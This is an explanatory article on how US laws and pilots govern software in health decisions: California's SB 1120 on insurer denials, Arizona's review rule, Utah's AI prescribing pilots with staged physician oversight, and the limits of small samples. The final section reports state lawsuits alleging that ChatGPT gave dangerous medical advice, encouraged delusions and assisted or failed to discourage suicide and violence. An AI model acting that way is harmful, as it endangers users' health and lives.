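California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about a group. The law covers algorithms of any kind, whether or not they count as AI.

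The law lets insurers approve care automatically. This is reasonable because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, which is less serious than the loss of treatment a patient can suffer from a mistaken denial.

State laws of this kind generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, the private Medicare plans at issue in the nH Predict litigation, because federal law overrides them. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that software may help to predict how long a patient will need care, but that they can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first assess the patient's current condition.

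A person can satisfy the wording of such rules by clicking "deny" on a screen the software has already filled in. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 tries to prevent this by requiring a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer has to read the patient's records, including facts the software never received, and have enough time to do so. Nobody could do that at one claim a second, the pace alleged in the suit against Cigna. The reviewer also has to be able to disagree with the software without being punished, which rules out targets for keeping the length of stays close to a forecast. The denial should give reasons specific to the patient, so that the family and their doctor can answer them.

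Regulators could test whether reviewers exercise independent judgement. A low rate of disagreement with the software doesn't show that they defer to it, because the software may be right. An insurer could hide the forecast from reviewers in a random sample of cases. If reviewers who see a forecast of 17 days tend to stop coverage on day 17, and those who don't see it choose many different dates for similar patients, the reviewers are relying heavily on the forecast. An insurer could also include some old cases with deliberately wrong forecasts, as researchers do with clinicians, and count how many of those forecasts the reviewers reject.

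### Utah lets software prescribe

Utah has gone further than most places by letting AI make some prescribing decisions. Through a state programme, it can relax certain rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers nearly 200 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Politico reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone.

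A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and the oversight has three stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
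| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

On the ten-level scale of automation, the pilot starts at level 5, where the system acts only with approval, and moves to about level 7, where the system acts and a person finds out later.

How much can 100 patients show? If a physician finds no serious errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

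3 / *n*.

That upper limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. A limit of 3% might be tolerable for a skin cream that may cause a rash, but it would not be for a blood thinner. Even the 250 renewals in Doctronic's pilot can't rule out a rate of 1.2%.

The weekly sample could miss serious errors for weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, two of them are seriously wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two, so it would take about ten weeks on average for the physician to see one. Checking the prescriptions most likely to be wrong, such as those for patients who also take other medicines, would find problems sooner, as would asking every patient a week later whether anything had gone wrong.

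A state can relax its own rules on prescribing but can't exempt a company from federal device law. Covington noted that the FDA's January guidance did not address prescription renewals by AI. The August discussion paper covers autonomous prescribing, and ranks prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection as less risky than automatically starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Utah's pilots are an early trial of that approach, but they will reveal little about rare harms because the acne pilot includes only a few hundred closely reviewed patients.

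### Suing over a chatbot's advice

Most people who ask a general chatbot about a symptom are outside all of these arrangements. No physician reviews a sample of the answers for the state. If the advice is bad, the only legal response may be a lawsuit afterwards.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. This reply is more about young users than about the accuracy of medical advice to adults.

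A legal claim about how a company described its product may let a court avoid deciding whether ChatGPT is a medical device. But anyone claiming that medical advice caused a particular injury would still have to show that the user followed it and would otherwise have acted differently. The chat log records the advice and perhaps the user's doubts about it, but usually not whether, for example, a man with chest pain had already decided to stay at home.
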